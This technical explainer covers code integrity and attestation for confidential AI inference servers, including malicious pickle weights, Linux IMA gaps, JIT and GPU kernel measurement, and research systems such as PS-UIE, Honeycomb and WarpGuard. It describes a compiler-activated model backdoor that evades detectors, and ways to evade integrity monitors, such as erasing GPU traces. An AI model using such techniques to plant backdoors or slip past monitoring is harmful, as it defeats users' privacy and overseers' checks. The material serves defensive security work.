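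A check on `execve`, `mmap` and `mprotect` covers compiled programs, libraries and memory that becomes executable. It doesn't cover Python source, because the interpreter already has execute permission and only reads the file. Much of an inference server is Python, so this is a large omission. Kernel modules and eBPF programs need their own checks, and so does code that the server compiles for the GPU, because it runs on a different processor.

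### Weights that run a program when the server opens them

Model weights should be only numbers, but at the time of the WhatsApp Private Processing audit, Meta stored them in pickle files, which can run code when opened. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and some of those instructions call a function by name. The function might assemble an array or run a shell command. Python carries out the instructions while it opens the file, before the server uses any weights.

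Hess and colleagues recorded this as TOB-WAPI-15. The affected machines were the one that ran the language model and the one that screened its output. In the auditors' scenario, an engineer at Meta hides code in a weights file, and the code sends users' data out of the VM. A hash of the weights does not prevent this, because the engineer submits the malicious file for approval and the server later loads that same file. Meta published the digests of its weights in a public log, but only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement could read the files themselves. Those reviewers would have struggled to find the code, because an attacker can disguise it and make it run only under certain conditions. The auditors nevertheless rated the finding as informational and the attack as difficult.

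They recommended two kinds of fix. The first is to load weights in a restricted mode of PyTorch, the library that opened the files. This mode does not run arbitrary functions, and it has been the default since version 2.6. The second is to use a file format that contains no instructions to carry out, such as safetensors. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Meta moved to vLLM, an open-source inference server that, according to Hess and colleagues, does not load models from pickle files. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, names safetensors as the format the company now uses.

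Meta did not fix the flaw that lets an engineer rename model files without changing their digest, but the new format also limits the damage that flaw can do. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have combined the two flaws. The engineer would add a spare file containing a malicious pickle, and reviewers would pay little attention to it because nothing on the server reads it. The engineer would then rename the files so that the server opened the spare file as weights. If a later version of the server accepted pickle files again, perhaps to support a new model, the renaming flaw would once more let an engineer take over the VM.

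### How Linux keeps a log of the files it uses

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is the part of Linux that hashes files before the kernel executes or reads them. It continues the chain of measurements from start-up into the running system. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture*, describe the procedure, which goes like this:

1. A program asks the kernel to execute, map or open a file that IMA's policy covers.
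2. The kernel reads the whole file and hashes it before the request goes ahead.
3. The kernel appends an entry to a log.
4. It extends a register in the TPM with a hash of that entry, and the program gets its file.
5. A verifier later requests the log and a signed copy of the register, replays the log from the start, and compares the result with the signed value.
6. The verifier looks up each file's hash in a list of reference values.

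A log entry looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
10 290f[..] ima-ng sha1:5955[..] /bin/sh
```

The fields are the register number, the hash that goes into the register, the entry format, the hash of the file's contents, and the file's path.

The toy arithmetic from the launch digest shows why an attacker can't delete a log entry without being detected. Suppose each extension multiplies the register by 7, adds the entry's hash and keeps the last two digits. Three files with the hashes 12, 30 and 45 take the register from 0 to 12, then 14, then 43. If the second file is a malicious plug-in and the attacker removes its entry from the log, the verifier's replay ends at 29, which doesn't match the 43 in the signed register.

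On SEV-SNP, the register belongs to an emulated TPM. A verifier can use the launch digest to check whether IMA was on, because Linux reads the name of a built-in IMA policy from the kernel command line. The `tcb` policy covers kernel modules, programs, files that a program maps as code, and every file that root opens for reading.

Some code never produces a log entry. Bohling and colleagues mention eBPF programs and standard input as known gaps. An eBPF program goes from a process's memory straight into the kernel. Standard input is the stream through which one program feeds data to another. If an administrator downloads a script and pipes it to Python, the log contains the hash of Python and nothing about the script. Machine code that a program makes in memory leaves no entry either, because there is no file to hash.

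Load-time measurement only partly covers scripts on a disk. *Measurement Bypass-Protection* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes the original design, in which the kernel could not recognise a script and relied on applications to request a measurement. The `tcb` policy now measures scripts that root reads. But careful operators run a server under an account with few rights, and then its Python imports don't appear in the log. If they run it as root, the log fills with every data file the server opens, and nobody has reference values for most of those. An operator can write a custom policy, but someone has to decide which of the files an interpreter reads are code.

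IMA is part of the kernel that it helps to check, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can stop IMA from making new entries, though they can't remove earlier ones. Even if the kernel is intact, a malicious disk may return different data after IMA has hashed a file.

### Recording a file and refusing it

Sailer and colleagues built IMA to record without interfering. If it detected an attempt to bypass measurement, such as a program opening a script for writing while another program was using it, it allowed the attempt but extended the register with a random number, which it then deleted. After that, no log could reproduce the register's value, so the machine failed attestation until someone restarted it.

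That suits a company that checks its own servers every few minutes, but it helps a chatbot's user much less. Suppose the app checks the log at 10:00, finds only approved files, and sends the question about the blood test. At 10:01 the server loads a plug-in that copies conversations. IMA records the plug-in correctly, but the new entry reaches the app only if the app requests the log again, and by then the server already has the question.

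Linux later gained a second function, IMA appraisal, which compares a file's hash with an expected value stored beside the file. In `enforce` mode, it denies access if the two differ. Another mode only logs mismatches, and a third accepts whatever is on the disk and saves its hash as the expected value. Operators use this third mode to set up a machine and should turn it off afterward. If the expected value is a plain hash, an attacker who can rewrite the file may be able to rewrite the hash too. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker lacks the signing key.

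When the kernel refuses to load unapproved code, the app no longer needs to track everything the machine loads. The user still needs to know that the machine started with enforcement on and with the right key, and that nobody could turn enforcement off afterwards. The launch digest can confirm the starting conditions, but the user depends on the kernel to keep enforcement on.

### A monitor that Linux cannot overwrite

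PS-UIE moves the decision out of the kernel. SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside one confidential VM. Software at level 0, the highest, can set which memory pages the lower levels may read, write or execute. Mao and Chang put a monitor at level 0, inside COCONUT-SVSM, and run Linux at level 1, so the monitor can block Linux from accessing the monitor's memory.

When a program requests execute permission through `execve`, `mmap` or `mprotect`, a hook in the Linux kernel pauses the request. The hook passes the monitor the path the program used, the file's role (program, loader or library) and the location of its code in memory. The monitor reads that memory itself and hashes the executable parts. It then searches its policy for a rule with the same path, role and hash, and applies a default action if it finds none. It writes the decision to a log in its own memory, extends a register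 of the emulated TPM with a hash of the entry, and sends the decision to the kernel, which grants the permission or returns an error to the program.

A trusted third party, such as the operator or an auditor, signs the policy. Each policy has a number, so an attacker can't bring back an old one that allowed a library with a known flaw. The signer can also tie a policy to an expected register value, so that the monitor installs it only on a machine that has loaded the expected software up to that point. Until the first policy arrives, the monitor records what is loaded but refuses nothing. The signer is supposed to inspect that record before approving anything.

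Mao and Chang assume that the hooks in Linux send every request to the monitor. This is a large assumption, because an attacker who controls the kernel can grant execute permission without sending a request. Such an attacker still can't forge an approval, change the policy or delete an entry from the log, so evidence of how the break-in began may survive. But the log will be missing any request that the altered kernel didn't send. PS-UIE therefore protects against a malicious program running on an uncompromised kernel. The hardware would allow a stricter design, in which the monitor itself withholds execute permission from Linux's pages, but PS-UIE leaves the final grant to Linux.

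PS-UIE doesn't check kernel modules, which can be used to corrupt the kernel. Mao and Chang cite an earlier system, VMPL-KMI, that measures modules from level 0 and then protects their code from changes. Neither system covers Python source, because PS-UIE checks compiled programs and libraries, and VMPL-KMI checks only modules.

The prototype takes about 4,100 lines of code in the Linux kernel and 2,500 in the monitor. On an AMD server, Mao and Chang measured how much longer each kind of request took than on the same machine without PS-UIE:

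| Request | With enforcement | With the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program of 4 KB | 1.11 times | 1.08 times |
| Start a program of 1 MB | 9.19 times | 8.49 times |
| Map one library | 1.71 to 3.29 times | 1.22 to 1.98 times |
| Map 16 libraries | 2.54 to 2.60 times | 1.30 to 1.33 times |

The fast path speeds up only refusals. It uses a Bloom filter, which summarizes a list compactly and can prove that an item is absent from it but not that it is present. Linux can refuse a file at once if the filter shows that no rule allows it, but must consult the monitor about every other file. The figure of about 1.3 times for 16 libraries therefore applies when Linux refuses them. For a healthy server, which loads libraries that the policy allows, the figure is about 2.5 times.

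The slowdowns affect loading, not the code once it runs. A server that normally maps its 16 libraries in 4 milliseconds would take about 10 with enforcement, once per start. Hashing accounts for most of the added time when a program starts, however, and larger files take longer to hash. The largest files in these tests were 1 megabyte, while some GPU computing libraries are hundreds of megabytes, so an AI server could take noticeably longer to start.

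### Why JIT compilers are a problem

PS-UIE prevents memory from being made executable if no file backs it. This blocks a common kind of attack, because an attacker who injects code into a running program needs such memory. It also blocks JIT compilers, which write new machine code into memory and then have Linux make it executable.

The monitor has no good way to tell code generated by a JIT compiler from code injected by an attacker. It could hash the memory, but nobody could have approved the hash of code that had only just been generated. The compiler's output may also depend on the type of processor and the data the program is handling, so an operator can't easily run the compiler in advance and publish a list of hashes. Allowing a trusted program to create executable memory would let JIT compilation work again, but it would also let an attacker who finds a bug in that program do the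 same.

The effect of the refusal depends on the software. Java can run without its JIT compiler by interpreting each instruction, but calculations become many times slower. Numba serves no purpose if it can't compile numerical Python functions on demand. Some tools write their new code to a library file and load that instead, but a strict default refuses the file because no rule in the policy has its hash.

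The usual solution is to compile the code in advance, save the result as files, and have someone approve their hashes. Meta's white paper lists a runtime kernel cache for the language model among the items Meta records in its public log. The cache presumably holds GPU kernels that Meta compiled beforehand. Each change of model, compiler or hardware requires a new cache with a new hash.

Mao and Chang describe the refusal for memory that starts out non-executable. Some programs request memory that is writable and executable from the beginning, and a monitor would need to apply the same rule to those requests.

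### Machines that accept no new code

Apple forbids loading new code after the measurement, and so avoids having to judge it, on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a server must offer no way to extend privileged access while it runs, for instance by loading more software. In a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, Apple adds that the servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, can't enter Developer Mode, and lack the tools that debugging requires. Apple enforces this through code signing, which stops software it has not approved from loading. In a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase, Apple also claims that code signing ensures the attestation includes all code on a server. Taken literally, this rules out JIT compilation on the main processor, since no attestation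 could already include its output.

Apple's servers load code after the kernel starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the first program on the server downloads signed bundles of code called cryptexes, installs them, and then restarts everything above the kernel. The regular services run only after that restart. Sentry found a flaw in this first program that allowed an attacker to write files as root, so a ban on late code depends on the security of the loader that runs before the ban takes effect.

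The ban also doesn't stop data from changing. ConductAtlas's record of the contents list of Apple's security guide includes a chapter on properties that operators can configure at runtime and assets that servers fetch from the cloud. Such settings can change what approved code does, as the host's configuration files can in Private Processing.

Apple published its rules in 2024 for servers that use its own chips. In June 2026, Stan reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia GPUs. The 2024 rules may therefore not describe every server that Apple now uses.

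A builder on Linux can come close to Apple's design with a read-only image. The kernel command line includes the root disk's root hash, and the builder mounts every writable file system with the option `noexec`, which stops Linux from executing files stored there or mapping them as code. The builder can compile the necessary drivers into the kernel, or load them early and then set a switch that blocks further modules until the next restart. The builder can also leave the eBPF system call out of the kernel so that it can't be used to load code.

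The `noexec` option doesn't stop Python from running a script in a writable folder, because the kernel executes Python, not the script. The builder has to leave interpreters out of the image or restrict where they look for code. A read-only disk also doesn't stop a program from creating code in memory and running it. Blocking that requires a refusal like the one in PS-UIE.

### Meta's package loader

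Meta's design accepts code from outside the image, but only at start-up. The measured root disk contains the operating system, a package loader and an attestation agent. The server software comes in a container, a package of an application with its libraries and settings. According to Meta, the host places the container in a shared folder, along with a manifest of expected hashes and a signed proof that the container's hash is in the public log. The package loader copies the container into the VM, hashes it, compares the hash with the manifest and the proof, and starts it.

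The loader does this only once, so Meta has to reset the VM to run another version. Meta says this limit avoids a gap between the time of the check and the time of use. If the container could change later, an app might hold a report about software that was no longer running.

Different versions of a container can run on the same base image, so the launch digest doesn't show which version a user has reached. For each connection, the attestation agent supplies this information by collecting the proofs for everything the VM has loaded and putting a hash of them in the report data, next to the hash of the connection key. The user's app checks that each proof is in the right category and hasn't expired or been revoked. The app relies on software in the VM for information about the container because the launch digest covers that software. If the loader or the agent had a bug, this information could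 be wrong even though the digest was correct.

The remaining routes for new code are limited. The only extra kernel modules the VM loads are the GPU drivers, and the model files use the safetensors format. While it runs, the VM keeps one channel to the host open to receive updated lists of revoked software, and it validates each file before accepting it.

Thijsman and colleagues let participants add code after attestation, on terms fixed in advance. Their system is for organisations that want to compute on shared data without trusting each other. The organisations agree on a manifest that names the participants, the programs, and the data each program may use. An agent in the VM accepts one manifest, refuses any other until a reset, and signs it so that everyone can check it. In the prototype, the agent checks which outside functions a submitted program would use and discards the program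 if the manifest doesn't allow them. Accepted programs run in a WebAssembly sandbox, which gives them no other access.

This limits what late code can reach without identifying the code. A chatbot might then run plug-ins nobody has reviewed, provided they can't open a network connection, but a plug-in could still give the user wrong answers. The slowdown ranges from almost none to about twofold, depending mostly on how a program uses memory.

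### What operators give up

Each restriction on late code also restricts the people who run the service:

| Design | Debugging | Updates | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA, recording only | Engineers can start any tool, but it appears in the log | Easy to install, but verifiers need the hash of every new file | One hash of each file before its first use |
| PS-UIE | Only tools that the policy allows | A new signed policy, without a restart | Slower loading, and no JIT compilation in ordinary memory |
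| Read-only image | Only tools in the image, where an intruder can use them too | A new image, a new launch digest and a restart | A check on each block that the kernel reads from the disk |
| Apple's servers | No shell, debugger or Developer Mode | A new release in the public log | No code made on the spot |
| Meta's package loader | No shell or console, but limited remote diagnostics | Separate releases of container and base image, each with a restart | Hashing at start-up |

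The ability to debug is probably the hardest thing to give up. If an ordinary server starts giving garbled answers, an engineer logs in, attaches a debugger and looks at the conversation that caused the trouble. These designs are meant to prevent engineers from seeing conversations, and Apple makes no exception during an outage. Meta's engineers get counters, such as total processor and memory use, and log messages that match patterns approved in advance. The list of patterns is part of the measured image, so an engineer who needs one more message has to change the code, get the change through review, and wait for a new release. Meta also built a diagnostic service into the VM that answers a small set of requests and limits how often anyone can make some of them. Its crash reports leave out any part of a program's call history that it can't identify, because that part might contain a user's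 data.

Meta allows unrestricted logs during set-up, from launch until the VM creates its connection key. The VM can't contain any user's data during set-up, and it can't return to set-up later. These logs help diagnose machines that fail to start, but not faults that only real conversations trigger.

Updates are slower but manageable. Meta releases a new base image every week to pick up kernel fixes. It starts new VMs, sends new traffic to them and shuts the old ones down, so users don't notice the restarts. Because the base image and container are separate, reviewers can concentrate on the part that changed. With a single read-only image, a one-line fix in the server would change the whole system's digest, and an outsider would have to confirm that nothing else had changed.

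## Does GPU attestation cover the code that runs on the GPU?

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode signs its own attestation report, which covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the programs that applications run on it. A language model uses many of these programs, called GPU kernels, for jobs such as multiplying matrices, and they do nearly all the arithmetic behind each answer. A server may also compile new kernels while it runs, after the processor and the GPU have produced their measurements.

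### What the GPU signs

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only together with a confidential VM on the main processor. The GPU blocks the host from most of its memory and control registers, and the VM and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together from patents and from experiments with the open parts of the driver on an H100 GPU. They describe attestation as follows:

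1. The factory gives each GPU a unique identity key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it derives a signing key from a secret on the chip and from measurements of its own firmware.
3. A verifier inside the VM checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one from the driver.
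4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

One of NVIDIA's lists has the misleading word "driver" in its name. A user on the company's developer forum loaded a modified kernel driver, and verification still passed. According to a reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements cover the firmware in the GPU's flash memory, the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and the GPU's fuses, which permanently store settings on the chip. The driver itself runs on the main processor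 as part of the Linux kernel, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check it directly.

This omission matters because the driver negotiates the secret that it and the GPU use to derive their encryption keys. A malicious driver could send those keys to the host without changing anything in the GPU's report.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the claims that its verification software can produce about a GPU. The latest version has 31 for each GPU, including whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled, and whether the report contains the verifier's random number. A forum user asked, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report could also identify the process or model on the GPU. None of the 31 claims identifies a process, a model, or a GPU kernel.

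### What the processor's report can add

A verifier normally checks both reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement for Intel TDX, and *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on clusters of confidential VMs, treats the processor as the trust anchor for the GPU. The driver runs inside the VM, so the builder can include it in the measurement like any other file.

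Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only signed GPU drivers. Secure Boot would have stopped the forum user's modified driver from loading. A root hash tied to the launch digest would also identify the exact driver.

| Item | In the GPU's report? | In the processor's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware in the GPU's flash memory | Yes | No |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes | Yes, if the file is on a measured disk |
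| Confidential mode and debug setting | Yes | No |
| Kernel driver | No | Yes, if it is on a measured disk |
| Inference server and GPU libraries | No | Yes, if they are on a measured disk |
| Model weights | No | Yes, if a root hash or the server's own check ties them to the digest |
| GPU kernels compiled in advance | No | Yes, if they are on a measured disk |
| GPU kernels compiled while the server runs | No | No |

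*EnclaveX* (2026) adds a third check, in which a runtime inside the VM measures the application and a kernel module signs the result. This made attestation about 1% slower. The verifier can then see which application started, which is useful if the launch digest covers only a base system. The application can still compile a GPU kernel afterwards, which is the case in the last row of the table.

### One GPU kernel, from Python to the launch

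A Python function in the inference server might take 1,000 numbers, double each one and add 1. PyTorch can run it with two GPU kernels from its own library, one that multiplies and one that adds. Both came with the PyTorch package, so a root hash over the disk covers them.

This is slow, because the GPU writes the doubled numbers to memory and then reads them back to add 1. A developer can speed it up by marking the function with `torch.compile`, which makes PyTorch build a single GPU kernel for the whole job:

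1. When the server first calls the function, PyTorch records its operations as a graph.
2. PyTorch merges the two operations and writes new source code for them. On NVIDIA GPUs it usually writes this in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that is embedded in Python.
3. Triton compiles the source to PTX, an intermediate language that, as Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, explain, stays the same across generations of NVIDIA GPUs.
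4. NVIDIA's assembler translates the PTX into native instructions for this particular type of GPU.
5. Triton saves the native code in a cache folder, by default in the user's home directory, so that the server can skip these steps next time.
6. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, copies the native code into the GPU's memory and launches it. If each block of threads handles 256 numbers, the server launches four blocks.

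The root hash covers the Python function, PyTorch, Triton and the assembler. It doesn't cover the Triton source from step 2, the PTX from step 3 or the native code from step 4, because none of them existed when the builder computed the hash. The GPU doesn't measure the native code when it arrives in step 6 either.

Triton names each cache entry with a hash of the compiler's inputs (the source, the compiler version and the options). This hash lets Triton find the right file, but it can't be used to detect whether someone has changed the native code inside.

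A CUDA program can also produce new code without PyTorch. If a library contains PTX but no native code for the server's GPU, the CUDA driver compiles the PTX when the program loads it and stores the result in its own cache.

As with JIT compilation on the main processor, an operator can't easily publish the hashes in advance. PyTorch may compile a function again when its input has a new shape, so a user's unusually long message could trigger a compilation hours after the app checked the report. Triton can also compile several versions of a GPU kernel, time them and keep the fastest. Two servers with the same launch digest may therefore run different native code even if both are working properly.

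Code is probably safe from the host on its way to the GPU. In an earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that CUDA obtains keys for encrypted transfers to the GPU. They inferred that these keys protect compiled GPU kernels in transit, but couldn't confirm it because the part of CUDA that launches kernels is closed source.

### Does anyone need to hash the compiler's output?

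An operator could reply that hashing the native code is unnecessary. If the verifier knows the compiler and the source, the output follows from them. Nobody hashes every number that a measured program computes, and machine code is just another thing for a program to compute. In outline:

```
native code = compile( source, options, input shapes, GPU type )
```

A root hash fixes the `compile` function and the source. The other inputs can vary, but the verifier doesn't need to know their values as long as every permitted value produces acceptable code. Timing several versions and keeping the fastest does no harm, since the same compiler produced all of them.

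This reply is mostly right for a carefully built server. It holds only if the VM controls or checks everything that enters the compiler, the output stays out of an attacker's reach until the GPU runs it, and the compiler preserves the program's meaning. Real deployments can break each of these conditions.

Compiling a large model can take minutes, so operators like to keep the cache of compiled code when a server restarts. If they put it on an ordinary disk supplied by the host, outside the protected machine, the host can replace the native code in a cache entry, and Triton will load the replacement without running the measured compiler. PyTorch also stores some of its cache as pickle data, so the host could insert Python code without writing a GPU kernel.

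An environment variable can move Triton's cache to another folder, so an unmeasured setting may be enough to cause the problem even if the server's image is otherwise sound. PyTorch can also share compiled results between servers through a Redis database. The database then becomes part of the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold), and everyone who can write to it must be trusted too.

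The simplest remedy is to keep the cache in the VM's encrypted memory and recompile everything after each restart. An operator who can't accept the delay can compile in advance and put the cache on a measured disk, much as Meta records a cache in its public log. A writable disk would need encryption and integrity checks with a key that never leaves the VM, and a way to detect if the host restores an old copy.

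Hugging Face, which hosts models and code, has a library that lets a Python program download compiled GPU kernels from its website at run time. The root hash covers the line of Python that requests the kernel, but it covers the downloaded file only if the measured code also contains the expected hash and checks the file against it. A version name is not enough, because the publisher could attach that name to a different file.

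*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an official compiler can cause harm even when it works as designed. Compilers speed up models by merging and reordering calculations. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, which wouldn't happen in ordinary algebra.

A toy computer that keeps three significant digits shows the effect. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If a compiler makes it add the two 4s first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

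Compiling a model normally changes its outputs only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared three image models before and after compilation, using three compilers, including PyTorch's, on a CPU and a GPU. The numerical outputs differed every time, by about a millionth or less, but the compiled models gave the same answers as the originals on all 100 random inputs.

Their attack amplifies a tiny difference. Suppose the next layer of the toy model subtracts 1,005, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies by 1,000. The original program then produces 0 and the compiled one produces 5,000. An attacker who designs the model can make this happen only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

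Chen and colleagues built six such models. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and the models' answers to clean inputs stayed the same. The attack also transferred to other combinations of compiler and hardware.

Here the compiler, the source and the weights could all have the right hashes, and a reviewer who tested the original model would still miss the backdoor. Testing the compiled model helps if the reviewer's machine and the server produce the same native code.

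Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody had tampered with. For 31 of them, they found inputs on which compilation changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of danger, because they searched for inputs on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied. The model has no firm answer on such inputs, so a small rounding difference can change its output.

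An operator could record what the compiler produced. According to Google Cloud, users can extend one of the runtime registers on TDX with their own measurements, so a server could add the hash of each new GPU kernel before launching it. If the server recorded every kernel correctly, the verifier would have an accurate list of hashes, but it would have no reference value for most of them unless it repeated the compilation.

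### Checking GPU code when it is loaded

Two research systems check GPU kernels at load time. SAGE makes sure that the right code reaches the GPU, and Honeycomb inspects the code itself.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed for GPUs without a confidential mode and tested on an A100. Such a GPU has no secret key to sign with, so SAGE relies on timing. A trusted program in an SGX enclave on the same computer sends the GPU checking code and random numbers. The code computes a checksum over itself that depends on those numbers, and the enclave checks both the checksum and the time it took.

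The checking code uses the GPU as fully as it can. An attacker who alters it has to add instructions to hide the change, and there is no idle hardware to run them on, so the checksum arrives late. For example, each thread already uses all the registers it can have, so extra values would have to go into slower memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4. Once the checksum passes, the checking code agrees on a key with the enclave, hashes the user's GPU kernel, and runs it.

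SAGE can therefore detect a GPU kernel that was replaced between the enclave and the GPU, but it can't verify whether the enclave should have sent the original kernel. Ivanov and colleagues also have to trust the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which both run outside the enclave, even though they assume the attacker controls the rest of the operating system.

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes an approach better suited to freshly compiled code. Its validator reads the native code of each GPU kernel, rather than checking for a known hash, and tries to prove that the code can only access permitted memory and jump to valid places within itself. The validator runs inside a confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than Linux, and the GPU runs only code that has passed.

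One example is a GPU kernel that fills an array. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes. The highest index is 127 × 256 + 255 = 32,767, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after the beginning of the array. Every write stays inside the permitted region if the array begins inside it and at least 131,072 bytes before its end. The validator derives a formula like this from the native code, and the system checks the actual starting address and number of threads at each launch.

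Honeycomb's validator reads native code, so the trusted computing base no longer includes the compiler. Honeycomb also removes the driver from the base. This is a large reduction, because the compiler tools and the driver for the prototype's AMD GPU each have about two million lines of code. The two language models in the tests, BERT and NanoGPT, ran about 2% slower with Honeycomb.

If a GPU kernel looks up an address in one array and uses it to access another, the validator can't determine the range of possible addresses, so the developer has to add a runtime check. The validator also rejects code that modifies itself or jumps to an address it computes while running. For GPU kernels from `torch.compile`, someone would have to extend PyTorch to supply the starting conditions the validator needs.

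Honeycomb also can't verify that the result is right. A GPU kernel that triples numbers instead of doubling them accesses the same memory and passes the same checks. Chen and colleagues' backdoored models would also pass if their memory accesses were valid.

### Hijacking a GPU kernel without changing its hash

Even a GPU kernel with a known hash can do something its author never intended. Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs have no equivalent of the execute permission on ordinary processors, and that programs can execute data pages and overwrite code pages.

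A bug in a GPU kernel can let an attacker redirect what a thread runs. Suppose a GPU kernel reserves space for ten numbers on its stack, the memory where a thread keeps temporary values, and an input makes it write twelve. The extra numbers may overwrite a return address, the location where the thread continues after a function ends. An attacker who controls the input can then send the thread to their own code or to another part of the existing program. The second option, known as return-oriented programming, leaves every instruction unchanged, so a hash of the GPU kernel still matches.

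Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can chain together pieces of code from a library that CUDA loads for every program. By changing a model's weights in GPU memory, they reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing in the worst cases. They analysed memory on an RTX 3080, a gaming GPU, and turned off address randomisation to make the work easier. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) studies return-oriented attacks on CUDA programs further and calls for protections designed for GPUs.

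NVIDIA's confidential mode shields the GPU from the host, but the malicious input in these attacks would come through the server's normal interface. The attacks would not change the GPU's report, because the report contains nothing about the GPU kernel.

### Tracing the path through a GPU kernel

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, tried to detect such attacks by recording which path a GPU kernel takes. Most of them work at NVIDIA, and their paper appeared in July 2026. Earlier research had developed control-flow attestation for programs on the main processor. WarpGuard extends it to the GPU and to the point where one processor hands work to the other. The paper distinguishes five classes of attack:

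| Class | What the attacker does | Example | How WarpGuard would detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hijacks the program on the main processor | A buffer overflow in the server | A jump that the program's map doesn't allow |
| B | Hijacks the GPU kernel as it runs | A return address overwritten on a GPU thread's stack | A jump that the GPU kernel's map doesn't allow |
| C | Alters the GPU kernel before it reaches the GPU | Native code patched in the server's memory | An unknown hash |
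| D | Substitutes another approved GPU kernel | A robot's obstacle detector replaced by a model for a different task | A known hash at the wrong place in the program |
| E | Changes the launch settings | Two blocks instead of four | Settings that differ from the approved ones |

In the earlier example, a class E attack would leave the GPU kernel intact but make it process only the first 512 of the 1,000 numbers. Neither a hash nor a record of the path through the kernel can reveal this, because each block still does what it should.

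WarpGuard works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, it analyses trusted copies of the programs and draws up a map of each one. The map lists blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. For every place where the main program launches a GPU kernel, a policy lists the approved hashes and launch settings.
2. At each launch, WarpGuard intercepts the request and sends the verifier the GPU kernel's hash, the settings and the place in the main program that made the request.
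3. While the GPU kernel runs, inserted code records which blocks of instructions it enters.
4. The verifier follows the record through the map and raises an alarm if it finds a jump that the map doesn't contain.

A GPU runs thousands of threads, which makes recording each one separately impractical. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard has one thread write a 16-byte record for the whole warp. For 1,024 threads, this takes 512 bytes per step instead of 16,384. When threads in a warp take different branches, the hardware runs the branches one after another, and one thread from each branch writes a record.

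Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard by reproducing one of Guo and colleagues' attacks, in which a buffer overflow diverts a GPU kernel from a function that adds 1 to a function that adds 10. Both functions were in the map, so a check for unknown code would have missed the attack. WarpGuard detected it because the return from the first function led to the second, which the map didn't permit.

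Tracing slows programs more when it records more. The tests used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, to run eight models for tasks such as image recognition. Function-level tracing, which records only the start of each function, made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Full tracing, which records every block of instructions, made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, handled 82.1 queries per second with function-level tracing and 20.5 with full tracing. On a set of scientific programs designed for larger machines, the average slowdown was 26.7 times with function-level tracing and 39.3 times with full tracing.

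None of the eight was a language model. If the same slowdowns applied to a chatbot, function-level tracing would lengthen a 10-second answer to between 19 and 69 seconds. It would also miss a diversion that stays within one function. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Some processors can trace jumps in hardware with less than 5% extra running time, but NVIDIA has no public equivalent for its GPUs.

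The prototype collects records from the main processor but doesn't verify them, and it prints the launch data for a person to inspect instead of enforcing the policies. Lindenmeier and colleagues therefore tested only class B and argued from the design that WarpGuard would catch classes C, D and E.

The prototype's hash is also weak. It uses 64-bit FNV-1a, a fast function not designed to resist deliberate collisions, and applies it to the position and opcode of each instruction, although one passage in the paper says it covers every byte of the instructions. If it covers only positions and opcodes, an attacker could change the constant in the doubling example from 2 to 3 and keep the same hash.

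WarpGuard's records stay in GPU memory until the main processor collects them, so an attacker who takes over a GPU kernel could erase them first. Collecting them more often gives the attacker less time to do this but takes more processing time. WarpGuard also relies on the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA being uncompromised, and it doesn't address attacks that inject new code into GPU memory.

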